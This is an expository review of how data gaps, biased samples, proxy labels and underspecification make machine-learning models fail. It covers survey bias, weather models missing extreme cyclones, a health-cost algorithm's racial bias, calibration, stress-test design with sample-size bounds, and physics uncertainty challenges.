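Young shows that if a fraction η of the n training examples comes from button 1, at least a quarter of the original 0.368 nats remains as long as nη(1 − 2ε)² is at most 1/2. When η is 1 in 10,000, this holds for up to about 7,800 examples, so at least 0.092 nats remain. The actual figure at 7,800 examples is about 0.23 nats, mainly because 46% of training sets of that size would contain no press of button 1.

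Deliberately pressing button 1 once therefore reduces the uncertainty more than collecting 7,800 ordinary examples does. Ordinary sampling needs 10,000 examples on average to produce one press of button 1, so a user who cares only about that button should be willing to pay thousands of times more for a deliberate press than for an ordinary example. Young calls these comparisons exchange rates between ways of collecting data.

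A common approach to choosing what to observe, which Young traces to Houlsby and colleagues (2011), is to choose the observation that gives the most information about J, the unknown hypothesis. Young's rule is to choose the observation with the highest value, which is that information minus what the observation would still give someone who already knew the answer.

The two rules can disagree. Give the machine a third button that always lights the same one of four colours, which the manufacturer chose at random without regard to button 1. J now covers the settings of both buttons, and the user still wants to predict button 1:

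| Next press | Information about J (nats) | Part to subtract (nats) | Value for predicting button 1 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Button 1 | 0.368 | 0.146 | 0.222 |
| Third button | 1.386 | 1.386 | 0 |

The common rule chooses the third button because it reveals the most about the machine, but that information doesn't help predict button 1. Dividing each observation's value by its cost would extend Young's rule to a fixed budget.

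Without an explicit list of hypotheses, analysts usually rank the candidates by the model's own uncertainty. Two recent studies suggest that this works better than expected, given the weaknesses of those estimates. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) concerns models that predict the energies of arrangements of atoms. The researchers added 500 arrangements from outside the training domain, with high-accuracy labels that are harder to obtain. Choosing the arrangements by estimated uncertainty beat choosing them at random by roughly 2.3 to 2.5 meV per atom for models first trained on less accurate labels, and by roughly 0.8 to 1.6 meV per atom for models without that training.

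The choice worked whether the researchers ranked the arrangements by estimated epistemic, aleatoric or total uncertainty. The estimates therefore seem useful for finding promising examples even if they do not separate the two kinds of uncertainty well. But the researchers had already decided to take all 500 from outside the training domain, and ranking candidates from inside it could not have led them to do that.

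*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) compared choosing which inputs to label by a method's own uncertainty estimates with choosing them by the model's true shortfall from the best possible prediction, which the researchers could calculate. In one set of tests, choosing by the true shortfall beat random choice for all fourteen methods, but for ten of them the method's own estimates did even better. This can happen because the shortfall at an input measures how wrong the model is there, whereas the value of a label depends on how much it improves predictions everywhere the user needs them.

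### Why a large sample can be worth very little

The two buttons are an extreme case, because one of them never appears in the data. More often every kind of case appears, but some are more likely to appear than others. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error this causes in the simplest learned quantity, an average. Take a population of N people, of whom n are in the sample, and let f = n/N. If $\bar G_n$ is the sample's average of some quantity G and $\bar G_N$ is the population's average, then

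$$\bar G_n-\bar G_N=\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\times\sigma$$

To derive the formula, let R be 1 for each person in the sample and 0 for everyone else. The sample average is the population average of RG divided by f, the population average of R. Subtracting $\bar G_N$ leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. That covariance is the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations, σ for G and √(f(1 − f)) for R, and dividing by f gives the formula. The derivation assumes only that the recorded answers are correct, so the formula holds however people came to be in the sample.

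The last factor, σ, is the difficulty of the problem. If everyone had the same value of G, sampling one person would be enough. The middle factor depends on the quantity of data and reaches zero only when the sample includes the whole population. Meng calls the first factor, ρ, the *data defect correlation*. It measures how strongly being in the sample correlates with having a high value of G. This is the factor that random sampling controls, by keeping it at around 1/√N, which is 0.00007 for the 230 million eligible voters in the United States.

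Meng used a large study of the 2016 US election to estimate a ρ of about −0.005 for reporting a vote for Donald Trump, meaning that Trump voters were slightly less likely to report their choice. This correlation is small, but it is about 75 times what random sampling would give. For a sample of 1% of voters, or 2.3 million people, the middle factor is 9.95 and σ is about 0.5, so the error is 2.5 percentage points, which is also the typical error of a random sample of 400 people.

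A larger sample would help if ρ stayed the same, since the middle factor in the formula falls as f grows. But ρ usually rises when more people enter the sample by the same route. Suppose 60% of a population is vaccinated and vaccinated people are twice as likely to answer a survey. They then make up 75% of the answers, whether 0.1% of the population responds or 1%. The value of ρ is about 0.010 in the first case and about 0.031 in the second, and this rise exactly cancels the benefit of the larger sample.

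Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021), found errors of this size in practice. They compared three surveys of US adults with counts of first COVID-19 vaccine doses from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In this table, the margins and the equivalent random samples are approximate calculations with σ = 0.5:

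| Survey | Responses per week | 95% margin if the sample were random | Error against the CDC, in points | Random sample with the same typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 | ±0.2 points | 17 | 9 people |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 | ±0.4 points | 14 | 13 people |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 | ±3.1 points | 4.2 | 140 people |

Bradley and colleagues likewise put the effective sample size of the largest survey below 10. Its ρ was only about 0.01, but with 250,000 responses from some 255 million adults, the middle factor is about 32. The CDC counts have errors too, and Bradley and colleagues repeated the analysis assuming the counts were off by 5% or 10%. With uptake around 60%, that is 3 or 6 points, far too little to explain an error of 17 points.

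*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to this work, accepts that the Facebook survey overestimated vaccination. It objects that ρ leaves out other survey errors, such as people misreporting their status, and that no single number can show whether a survey is suitable for every purpose. For example, a survey that is wrong about the level may still be right about the trend. That holds if the bias stays constant, but the vaccination bias probably didn't, because there was almost nothing to overestimate before vaccination began. If vaccinated people were always twice as likely to answer, the survey would show 18% when the truth was 10% and 75% when it was 60%, so it would overstate the rise as well.

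Surveys in other countries have similar problems. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that in India a survey with a median of 25,000 responses was wrong by 37 points on average, and one with 2,700 was wrong by 14. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 surveys with a vaccination benchmark and found 29 significantly off, in both directions, with a median error of 9.8 points. Small surveys can therefore be inaccurate too. Researchers could detect all of these errors because they had a count that did not depend on who answers surveys.

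Analysts can also use such a count to correct a survey, by weighting the answers so that the vaccinated share matches the count. This corrects other estimates, such as how many people refuse the vaccine, only to the extent that respondents resemble non-respondents with the same vaccination status. When analysts combine sources, Meng advises giving small, high-quality ones far more weight than their size suggests. Weighting by number of responses would give the Facebook survey 250 times the weight of the Axios–Ipsos poll, while weighting by effective size would give the poll about 16 times the weight of the Facebook survey.

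### Conditions missing from a weather model's data

Unlike an average, a neural network might make up for missing cases by learning general rules that also apply to them. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025) with FourCastNet, a network that forecasts global weather in six-hour steps. They trained versions of it on the weather record from 1979 to 2015 with different storms removed, then tested them on 20 Category 5 storms, the strongest class, from 2018 to 2023.

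Sun and colleagues measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. They trained one version of the model on the full record. For a second version, they removed every sample with a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics, which excluded roughly the storms of Categories 3 to 5 and a quarter of the data. For a third, they removed the same number of samples at random but kept all the strong storms. They trained each version five times from different starting points.

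The clearest example is Hurricane Lee, which intensified very rapidly in 2023. Almost all forecasts from the full version and the randomly reduced version reached a pressure below 970 hPa, the threshold for Category 5 in this dataset, though about a day late. The version without strong storms first forecast that Lee would weaken and never went below 980 hPa in five days. It predicted a Category 3 storm, and nothing in its output indicated an error. It failed in the same way across all 20 storms, and when a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it predicted weakening.

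Lack of data can't explain the failure, because the randomly reduced version had equally few samples and did well. All three versions scored about the same on standard measures of global weather, so those scores did not reveal the failure. The network's training data did include such low pressures, in storms outside the tropics. But those storms get their energy from temperature differences between air masses, whereas tropical cyclones get it from condensing water vapour, so pressure and wind are related differently in the two. Examples that matched the missing storms in one variable did not make up for the lack of examples with the same mechanism.

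Strong tropical storms from other oceans were a much better substitute. Sun and colleagues trained two more versions, one without strong storms from the western Pacific and one without those from the North Atlantic. Each version forecast that every test storm in the ocean whose strong storms it lacked would intensify, often to well below 970 hPa. The version without strong western Pacific storms did about as well as the full version on 3 of the 13 test storms there, but it was usually less accurate, perhaps because it was trained on fewer strong storms overall. The western Pacific supplied about 51% of the storms removed from the tropics as a whole, and the North Atlantic about 9%.

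An analyst looking for missing examples should therefore start with cases that have the same mechanism, even if they come from another place. Such cases are hard to collect for weather, because researchers can't create hurricanes and the strongest storms occur only a few times a year. Giving rare storms more weight in training is easy, but it works only if the record contains some.

Extreme storms can also be generated artificially. Sun and colleagues consider physics-based simulation the more promising source of synthetic storms, but they point out that inserting a simulated storm into a realistic global weather pattern could cause unphysical forecasts. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, avoid this step by searching for a small change to the starting conditions of a real storm that makes a weather model turn it into an extreme one. From Hurricane Fiona, which travelled north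 over the Atlantic in 2022, they produced a storm that turned west as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. Such storms are only as realistic as the model that produces them, and a network trained on them will learn that model's errors.

Later results also limit how far the failure generalises. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a network that generates rainstorms. The researchers withheld the most severe storms from its training data, but the network still generated many storms in that range, some approaching the longest and most intense of those withheld. The two results do not conflict, because generating plausible rainstorms is a different task from forecasting a particular cyclone, but an analyst has to test each kind of extreme separately.

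*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluated three newer weather models on 178 tropical cyclones. The operational versions improved on a leading physics-based forecast by a larger proportion near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. But these models learned from records that include strong cyclones, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would forecast a storm stronger than any on record.

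### A label closer to the real question

A model with examples from every relevant condition can still learn the wrong thing if the recorded outcome is not the one its users care about. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm is meant to find people with complex health needs, but it predicts how much their care will cost. Cost is a convenient label because insurers already record it.

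Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The programme automatically identifies patients for enrolment if their score is above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Because of unequal access to care, less money is spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Across the whole sample, average spending works out at about $4,400 per chronic condition for Black patients and $6,300 for White patients.

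More cost data would have made the cost predictions more precise without changing this gap. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then changed the label, retraining the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%, according to the trade publication HealthExec.

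The new label took relatively little work, mainly linking diagnoses and laboratory results already in the hospital's records to the scores. But recorded diagnoses depend on access to care, since a doctor can only diagnose patients who come in. In this sample, Black patients had 4.3 outpatient visits a year, while White patients, who were healthier, had 4.9. A count of diagnoses may therefore understate illness among Black patients, though probably much less than cost does. Laboratory values such as blood sugar offer a partial check because they do not depend on a doctor's judgement, although someone still has to order the test.

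### Experiments that intervene

Even a perfect measure of illness would not show which patients the programme helps most. Obermeyer and colleagues note that this is a question about cause and effect. Health systems avoid answering it by assuming that patients with the greatest needs benefit most.

Records of past patients may not be enough to test that assumption. Suppose enrolled patients average two hospital admissions a year and other patients average one. Perhaps the programme does nothing and doctors enrol sicker patients. Or perhaps doctors enrol much sicker patients, who would have had four admissions a year without the programme, and the programme halves that number. Both explanations predict the same records, so the programme's effect cannot be determined from them, however many patients they cover.

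An experiment can distinguish the explanations with few patients. A hospital could take 40 people whom doctors would normally enrol and toss a coin to decide who joins. If the programme does nothing, both groups should average two admissions over the next year. If it halves admissions, the group left out should average four. If admissions vary as independent random events would, the standard error of the difference is about 0.55, so a difference of two would be easy to detect.

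Deciding enrolment by coin toss adds information because the toss, unlike a doctor's decision, does not depend on how sick a patient is. In Meng's terms, it keeps the correlation between enrolment and sickness close to zero. Training a game-playing agent on a few altered levels works in the same way, because those levels separate two goals that ordinary levels always reward together.

The experiment's main drawback is that some patients go without help they might need, and its results take a year to arrive. A hospital can reduce the harm by randomizing only when it has more eligible patients than places, but the result then applies to patients near the cut-off, who may benefit less than the sickest ones. Patients who agree to take part may also differ from those who refuse, a selection effect that a larger trial recruited the same way would not remove.

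### Calibration and independent instruments

If the measurements themselves are at fault, calibrating against something of known value is often the easiest remedy. Ten weighings of the 20 kg dumbbell give an estimate of the bathroom scale's 2 kg offset with a standard error of 0.32 kg. Subtracting this estimate from the average of 100 weighings of a person reduces the typical error from 2.00 kg to 0.33 kg.

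Nearly all of the remaining error comes from the calibration. Even unlimited weighings of the person would only reduce the error to 0.32 kg, but ten more weighings of the dumbbell would reduce it to 0.24 kg. When both kinds of reading are equally noisy and the total number of readings is fixed, it is best to divide them evenly between the person and the dumbbell. Many analysts would take far fewer readings of the dumbbell, since its weight isn't what they want to know.

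The dumbbell can also introduce errors. If it actually weighs 19.5 kg, the person's corrected weight will be half a kilogram too high, and repeating the calibration will not help. The scale's error may also grow with the load. If the scale reads about 2.9% too high, the error is 2 kg for a 70 kg person but only 0.6 kg for a 20 kg dumbbell. Subtracting 0.6 kg from the person's reading would still leave it 1.4 kg too high. A second known weight near 60 kg would reveal the problem, because the scale would be wrong by 1.7 kg there. Calibration therefore works best close to the conditions in which people will use the instrument.

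When no known reference exists, as with the expansion rate of the universe, scientists can measure the same quantity with instruments that work in different ways. Taking more readings from one scale doesn't reduce the error from its unknown offset, but averaging across several scales does if each has its own offset. If the offsets are typically 2 kg in either direction, the average of four scales has a typical error of 1 kg, and the average of sixteen has a typical error of 0.5 kg.

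This works only to the extent that the offsets are independent. If all sixteen scales come from a factory whose design adds 1 kg to every reading, their average will still be about 1 kg too high, and their agreement will make the result look more reliable than it is. Similarly, a second online survey would have been a poor check on the Facebook survey of vaccination, because both would have missed people who rarely go online. The CDC counts came from records of doses given, so although they could contain many other errors, they could not be skewed by who chose to answer a survey.

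An independent instrument usually takes the most effort, because someone has to build or find one and work out its errors from scratch. If its readings differ from the first instrument's, the analyst learns that at least one is wrong, but not which. Before building or finding one, the analyst should list the errors that would affect both instruments, because comparing their readings cannot reveal those errors.

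## Designing stress tests and reading their results

After revising a model's assumptions or collecting new data, an analyst still needs to know whether the model fails where people will use it. A stress test can reveal or bound the remaining uncertainty, but it can't remove it.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) makes the best-known case for stress tests. If a training procedure is underspecified, it can produce many models that have equal held-out scores but may behave differently on other data, and the random starting point decides which one the user gets.

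Their simplest example is a forecast of an epidemic. In a standard model, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D is the number of days for which they stay infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine this difference but not β and D separately. If infections grow at a rate of 0.2 a day, all of these pairs fit:

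| Days infectious, D | Transmission rate, β | Share of the population infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 15% |
| 20 | 0.25 | 48% |

D'Amour and colleagues found that the starting value of D determined which pair of parameter values the fitting program returned, and that forecasts of the peak could differ by orders of magnitude. The model class was correct, because they had generated the data from the same equations. Medical data on how long patients stay infectious would settle which pair is right, but more early case counts would hardly help.

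They then looked for the same problem in image classifiers. They trained fifty copies of a network called ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. D'Amour and colleagues also trained thirty copies of BiT, a larger network that had first learned from 300 million other images. They tested all of them on ordinary held-out photographs, on artificially corrupted versions of those photographs, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, in percentage points:

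| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If their accuracies on pixelated images followed a bell curve, the best and worst of the fifty copies would be about 11 percentage points apart. A user who checked only accuracy on ordinary images could not have detected this difference.

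But the average drop in accuracy is much larger than the spread among the copies. Pixelation lowered the accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies by 56 points on average, so even the best copy classified pixelated images poorly. Underspecification explains why the copies differ, but most of the lost accuracy comes from something they share.

#### Eyes and skin

Two medical examples are closer to practical use. The first is a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions that differed only in the random starting point of the last stage of training, then tested them on a type of camera that was missing from the training data. Performance varied more between versions on the new camera than on the standard test. The new camera's test set was much smaller (287 images against 3,712), but they found that chance was unlikely to explain the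 difference (p = 0.007). Two of the versions gave similarly accurate probabilities on all four familiar cameras, but the accuracy of their probabilities clearly differed on the new one.

The evidence from the second model, which classifies skin conditions, is weaker. Ten versions varied more in accuracy within some skin types than overall, but smaller groups give noisier results. D'Amour and colleagues therefore shuffled the skin-type labels at random and measured how much accuracy varied between versions in these artificial groups. Only skin type IV, with 798 images, varied significantly more than the shuffled groups (p = 0.03). With four skin types tested, at least one result this extreme would occur by chance about 11% of the time if the tests were independent. D'Amour and colleagues call the finding exploratory.

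These models are old, and the experiments varied little besides random seeds, so they do not measure the full range of models that a training procedure could return. But the argument does not depend on these particular networks, because whenever held-out data cannot distinguish two models, other information is needed to show which one is safer to use.

### Turning a worry into a test

A useful stress test begins with a requirement that a result could contradict. "The model should be robust" is too vague. "The model misses fewer than 5% of diseased eyes photographed with this camera" tells the analyst what to collect and what to count. D'Amour and colleagues call such a statement a contract, and describe three kinds of test for checking one:

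| Kind of test | What the analyst does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| By subgroup | Splits held-out data into groups and compares the model's performance in each | Accuracy for each skin type |
| Under shift | Measures performance on data from changed conditions | Photographs from a new camera |
| One change at a time | Alters one feature of an input and compares the outputs | "A doctor is walking" compared with "a man is walking" and "a woman is walking" |

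Subgroup tests are usually the easiest to run because they need only existing data with group labels. They cannot reveal failures in groups that are missing from the data, and they provide little information about very small groups, such as skin type V in the skin study, which had only 109 images.

Tests under distribution shift are closer to actual use, but they need new labelled data and don't identify the cause of a failure. If accuracy falls at a new hospital, the reason could be the camera, the patients or the way doctors there record diagnoses.

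Changing one feature at a time makes the cause much clearer. It often needs no new labels, because a change that leaves the right answer the same should not affect the output. D'Amour and colleagues used the sentences in the table to test 100 versions of the language model BERT, trained to rate how similar two sentences are. A version that links professions with gender rates "a nurse is walking" as more similar to the sentence about a woman. The correlation between these ratings and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions, although all of them were about equally accurate on the ordinary task.

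The altered inputs in a stress test may be unrealistic. D'Amour and colleagues shifted the recorded time of day in hospital records to test whether a model that predicts acute kidney injury relied on hospital routines, such as when staff order blood tests, instead of on the patient's condition. But kidney function also varies over the day, as they acknowledge, so the shift removed some genuine medical information too.

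An analyst can also search for the small input change that most degrades a model's predictions. *Scientific AI systems require domain aware robustness validation* (2026) reports that small, structured input changes destabilized scientific models in every field it covered, even models that were highly accurate under normal conditions. Such a search can prove that a failure is possible, but it does not show how often the failure would occur in use, because natural inputs are not selected to make the model fail.

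Passing one stress test is weak evidence that a model will pass another. D'Amour and colleagues ran a dozen stress tests on 100 versions of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Results on different tests were mostly weakly correlated, except where two tests targeted the same weakness. A version that coped well with spelling mistakes was not reliably better at handling numbers. The analyst therefore needs a separate test for each failure that matters, and an average over many tests can hide the most important failure.

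### How many trials a test needs

Suppose a clinic wants to use an eye-screening model with a new camera and requires it to miss fewer than 5% of diseased eyes. The clinic collects photographs of diseased eyes, one per patient, and counts the misses. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of no misses in n photographs would be 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. So after 59 photographs without a miss, the clinic can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%. More generally, after n trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence.

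A test that allows no misses also rejects many good models. Allowing one or two misses makes the test fairer, but it takes more photographs to support the same claim:

| Misses allowed | Photographs needed | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 1% | Chance of passing if it is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% | 55% |

The clinic has to choose a row before it sees any results. Suppose it plans for 59 photographs, finds one miss, and then adds 34 more photographs to reach the second row. A model with a true miss rate of 5% would pass this test 7.5% of the time, not 5%. Lowering the requirement after a failure is worse, because the test then no longer protects against any particular miss rate.

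#### Where the bound holds

The limit of 5% applies to patients like those in the test, photographed with the same camera in the same way. Suppose 2% of such patients also have cataracts, and the model misses the disease in all of them but in nobody else. Its overall miss rate is 2%, so it has a 30% chance of passing the 59-photograph test. At a clinic where 30% of the patients have cataracts, it would miss 30% of cases.

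Splitting the results by subgroup can expose this, but leaves fewer trials in each subgroup. If ten of the 59 patients have cataracts and the model misses none of them, the upper limit on its miss rate for cataract patients is still 26%. The clinic would need 59 cataract patients to support the same claim about them as about patients overall.

The calculation also assumes independent trials. Fifty-nine photographs of six patients would provide much weaker evidence than 59 photographs of different patients, because whatever makes one photograph difficult probably affects the patient's other photographs too.

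Finally, the bound covers only the model the clinic tested. D'Amour and colleagues warn that a stress-test result describes one trained model, not the method that produced it. If the supplier retrains the model every month, the clinic must either test each version or test enough versions to learn about the training procedure. The same arithmetic applies, with each version counted as one trial. If ten versions all meet the requirement, up to 26% of future training runs could still produce one that does not. D'Amour and colleagues could detect differences among ten versions, but showing that bad versions are rare would take far more.

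### What a failed test suggests

Training several versions also helps the analyst choose a remedy. If some versions fail and others pass, the training data are compatible with acceptable behaviour, and the analyst can look for an extra criterion that selects it. This need not reduce ordinary accuracy. In the kidney example, fifteen versions scored almost equally on standard data, but their scores diverged when D'Amour and colleagues shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests with no direct bearing on the diagnosis. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the time of day did just as well on ordinary held-out data, so the model did not need to use the hospital routines reflected in the records.

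Averaging the versions is a less reliable remedy. It works well for ordinary accuracy, but D'Amour and colleagues point out that if some versions behave badly under shift, the average may not do better than one carefully chosen version.

If every version fails in the same way, choosing among them will not help. Sometimes the training data favour the wrong behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious moles. Ink does predict cancer in such photographs, so a model that ignored it would score worse on held-out data. But ink would be no use to a model meant to examine moles before a doctor does. In other cases, the data lack the relevant examples. Sun and colleagues trained five versions of a weather model without strong tropical storms, and all five failed on such storms, whatever their starting point. Both problems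 call for different data or a better assumption, and correcting the reliance on ink will probably lower held-out accuracy.

### Hidden changes in physics

Physicists have built public competitions around this kind of test. The FAIR Universe project scores methods on simulated data with systematic changes whose size the participants do not know. *FAIR Universe HiggsML Uncertainty Dataset and Competition* (Benato, Bhimji and colleagues, 2024) describes the project's first challenge, in which participants had to estimate how many Higgs bosons a dataset contained relative to the number that standard theory predicts. They looked for Higgs bosons that decay into pairs of tau particles. According to *Fair Universe Higgs Uncertainty Challenge* (Chakkappai, Bhimji and colleagues, 2025), the main background process also produces tau pairs and is a thousand times more common.

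The organisers distorted the test data in six ways. Three distortions changed the measured energies of particles, as a badly calibrated detector would, and three changed the amount of background. Participants received a program that could produce all six distortions, but they were not told how large each distortion was in any test dataset. For each dataset they had to give an interval that would contain the true value 68.27% of the time.

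The score rewards narrow intervals and penalizes wrong coverage:

$$\text{score}=-\ln\big((w+0.01)\,f(c)\big)$$

Here $w$ is the average width of the intervals and $c$ is their coverage. The factor $f(c)$ is 1 when coverage is within two standard errors of 68.27%, and grows rapidly outside that range. It grows faster when coverage is too low than when it is too high, because particle physicists consider understating an uncertainty worse than overstating it. Without this factor, a participant could win by reporting very narrow intervals.

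Two entries tied for first place with scores of −0.582 and −0.576, a difference too small to rank them, and the third scored −2.16. The same three had scored 0.878, 0.823 and 0.179 on the public leaderboard. The two sets of scores are not comparable, so the drop is not evidence of overfitting. The organisers used many more trials (simulated datasets) in the final round, and the coverage penalty becomes stricter as the number of trials grows. Coverage of 63% brings no penalty with 100 trials but lowers the score by about 2 with 1,000.

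One of the winning teams, from Vienna, built a model of the data with a parameter for each unknown distortion and estimated these parameters from the test data, together with the number of Higgs bosons. Its intervals were 20% narrower than those of a more traditional analysis that sorts the collisions into bins. This is often the best way to handle a systematic uncertainty, but it only works if someone knows the form the uncertainty takes. Benato and colleagues likewise point out that the challenge as a whole covers "known unknowns" and not unexpected biases.

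The challenge also had a small loophole. The true value was never above 3, so participants narrowed their intervals by cutting them off there, without improving the physics. A real experiment has no such limit. Stress test designers should check whether a model could pass because of a feature that exists only in the test.

#### New universes and foreign physics

The second challenge is about the large-scale structure of the universe. Matter's gravity slightly distorts the images of distant galaxies, an effect called weak lensing, and astronomers use these distortions to map the matter. In *FAIR Universe Weak Lensing ML Uncertainty Challenge* (2026), Dai, Chang and colleagues gave participants simulated maps from 101 model universes, which differ in how much matter they contain and how clumpy it is. In the first phase, participants had to estimate these two quantities, with uncertainties,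 from new maps.

The public leaderboard used maps of the same 101 universes. For the final results, in a second paper with the same main title, Dai, Chang and colleagues (2026) also tested the leading entries on ten new universes (higher scores are better):

| Team | New maps of the 101 universes | Maps of ten new universes |
|---|---|---|
| Cmbagent | 11.703 (first) | Not among the top six |
| Transatlantic Dream Team | 11.654 (second) | 10.988 (sixth) |
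| Shubhojit | 11.599 (third) | 11.361 (first) |

Dai and colleagues attribute the change in ranking to the public data having only 101 universes, which made overfitting easy. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from small differences on only ten new universes, but the winner on those ten was clearly ahead. The stated uncertainties of the two teams with results in both columns still had close to the right coverage on the new universes.

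Even the new universes followed the same simulated physics as the training data. In the second phase, some test maps come from simulations with different physics, and participants get no examples of these maps and no description of what changed. They must score each test map on how unlike the training data it seems. The organisers measure what share of the maps with different physics a method detects when it wrongly flags between 0.1% and 5% of the normal maps.

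Participants can submit entries until October 2026, so the published results come only from the organisers' own simple methods:

| Method | Score for estimating the two quantities | Average share of foreign maps detected |
|---|---|---|
| Power spectrum (clumpiness at each scale) | 4.58 | 21% |
| Neural network that estimates the two quantities | 8.68 | 11% |
| Neural network that compresses and reconstructs maps | – | 13% |

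Random guessing would detect about 1%. The traditional power spectrum was much worse than the neural network at estimating the two quantities, but better at detecting foreign physics. This is probably because the network reduces each map to two numbers, which the detection method then compares with the best-fitting universe. That universe also has two adjustable numbers, so an almost perfect fit is nearly always possible, whatever physics produced the map. The power spectrum keeps more numbers, so a mismatch is easier to detect. Even the best of these methods missed almost four-fifths of the foreign maps.

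Physicists do not yet have an agreed standard for testing robustness. The VERaiPHY series, which includes the review by Haußmann and colleagues, aims to provide statistical standards for machine learning in physics. Grosso, Winterhalder and colleagues (2026) write in *VERaiPHY*, their introduction to the series, that physicists have paid less systematic attention to robustness than to performance. The *IRIS-HEP 2026 Statistical Ecosystem Blueprint White Paper* (2026) lists model robustness among the topics of the series, but the companion article on robustness does not seem to have appeared by early October 2026.

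### Whether ordinary accuracy is enough

Stress tests take time and data, and some evidence suggests that they add little. Miller and colleagues reported in 2021 that models with higher accuracy on ordinary test data are often more accurate under distribution shift too. If so, an analyst could choose the model with the best held-out score without running stress tests.

Ordinary accuracy can separate a much better model from a much worse one, but it is a poor guide for choosing among models that score almost equally, a choice analysts often face at the end of a project. The image classifiers of D'Amour and colleagues show both patterns. BiT was more accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary images and on all five stress tests, where it led by 12 to 42 points. Among copies of the same network, however, ordinary accuracy was only weakly related to accuracy under stress. For the corrupted images, D'Amour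 and colleagues could not rule out a correlation of zero.

In a second example, from genetics, D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models that predict a person's eye pressure from genetic variants. The models used different but closely correlated variants and did about equally well on British test data. Their ranking on that data had a correlation of only 0.135 with their ranking on people from other backgrounds.

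Even if ordinary accuracy and accuracy under a shift are perfectly correlated, an analyst can't predict one from the other until someone has measured accuracy under that shift at least once. The ResNet-50 copies that got 75.9% of ordinary images right got 61% right after a change in brightness and 9% after a change in contrast.

Clear exceptions have also appeared since 2021. For example, the weather models of Sun and colleagues failed on strong storms, and their global scores did not reveal this. Ordinary accuracy is a sensible first filter when earlier tests have shown that it predicts accuracy under the same kind of shift, but it should not replace testing for failures that would do serious harm.

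### Failures that nobody thought of

A more fundamental limitation is that a test covers only the failures its designer had in mind, however many trials it includes. The clinic's 59 photographs don't show what happens if a software update alters the camera's colours.

Analysts can partly get around this by sampling conditions at random instead of choosing them. Suppose a supplier randomly picks ten of the hospitals that might buy its model, and the model meets the requirement at all ten. The supplier can then be 95% confident that the model would fail at no more than 26% of those potential buyers. This limit covers every cause of failure that varies between hospitals, including causes nobody has named. It is weak because the sample size is the number of hospitals, not the number of patients. Testing thousands more patients at the same ten hospitals would not lower it, and lowering it to 5%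 would take 59 hospitals, if the model passed at all of them. The limit also does not cover changes that have not yet reached any hospital.

Someone other than the developers can also design the test, as in the second phase of the weak-lensing challenge. Outsiders will not share all of the developers' assumptions, but they too can include only changes they can imagine and simulate. In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, D'Amour and Heller (2021) recommend revising stress tests repeatedly, since both the requirements for a model and the world around it keep changing.

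### When a test becomes training data

A stress test loses its value if developers use it to choose between models. Suppose every version of the eye-screening model has a true miss rate of 5%. Each then has just under a 5% chance of passing the 59-photograph test. If the developers try 20 versions and the results are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes. If they test every version on the same photographs, the results would be correlated and the chance would be lower, but still well above 5%. The developers would then report that a model had passed, even though it is no better than the versions that failed.

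The simplest protection is to divide the test data before development begins. Developers can use one part as often as they like, while someone else keeps the other for a single final test. The two parts should differ in their conditions as well as their examples, for instance by coming from different hospitals. In the weak-lensing challenge, for example, the public leaderboard used new maps of universes that were already in the training data, so its scores could not reveal overfitting to those universes. Language models pose a further difficulty, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently in use.

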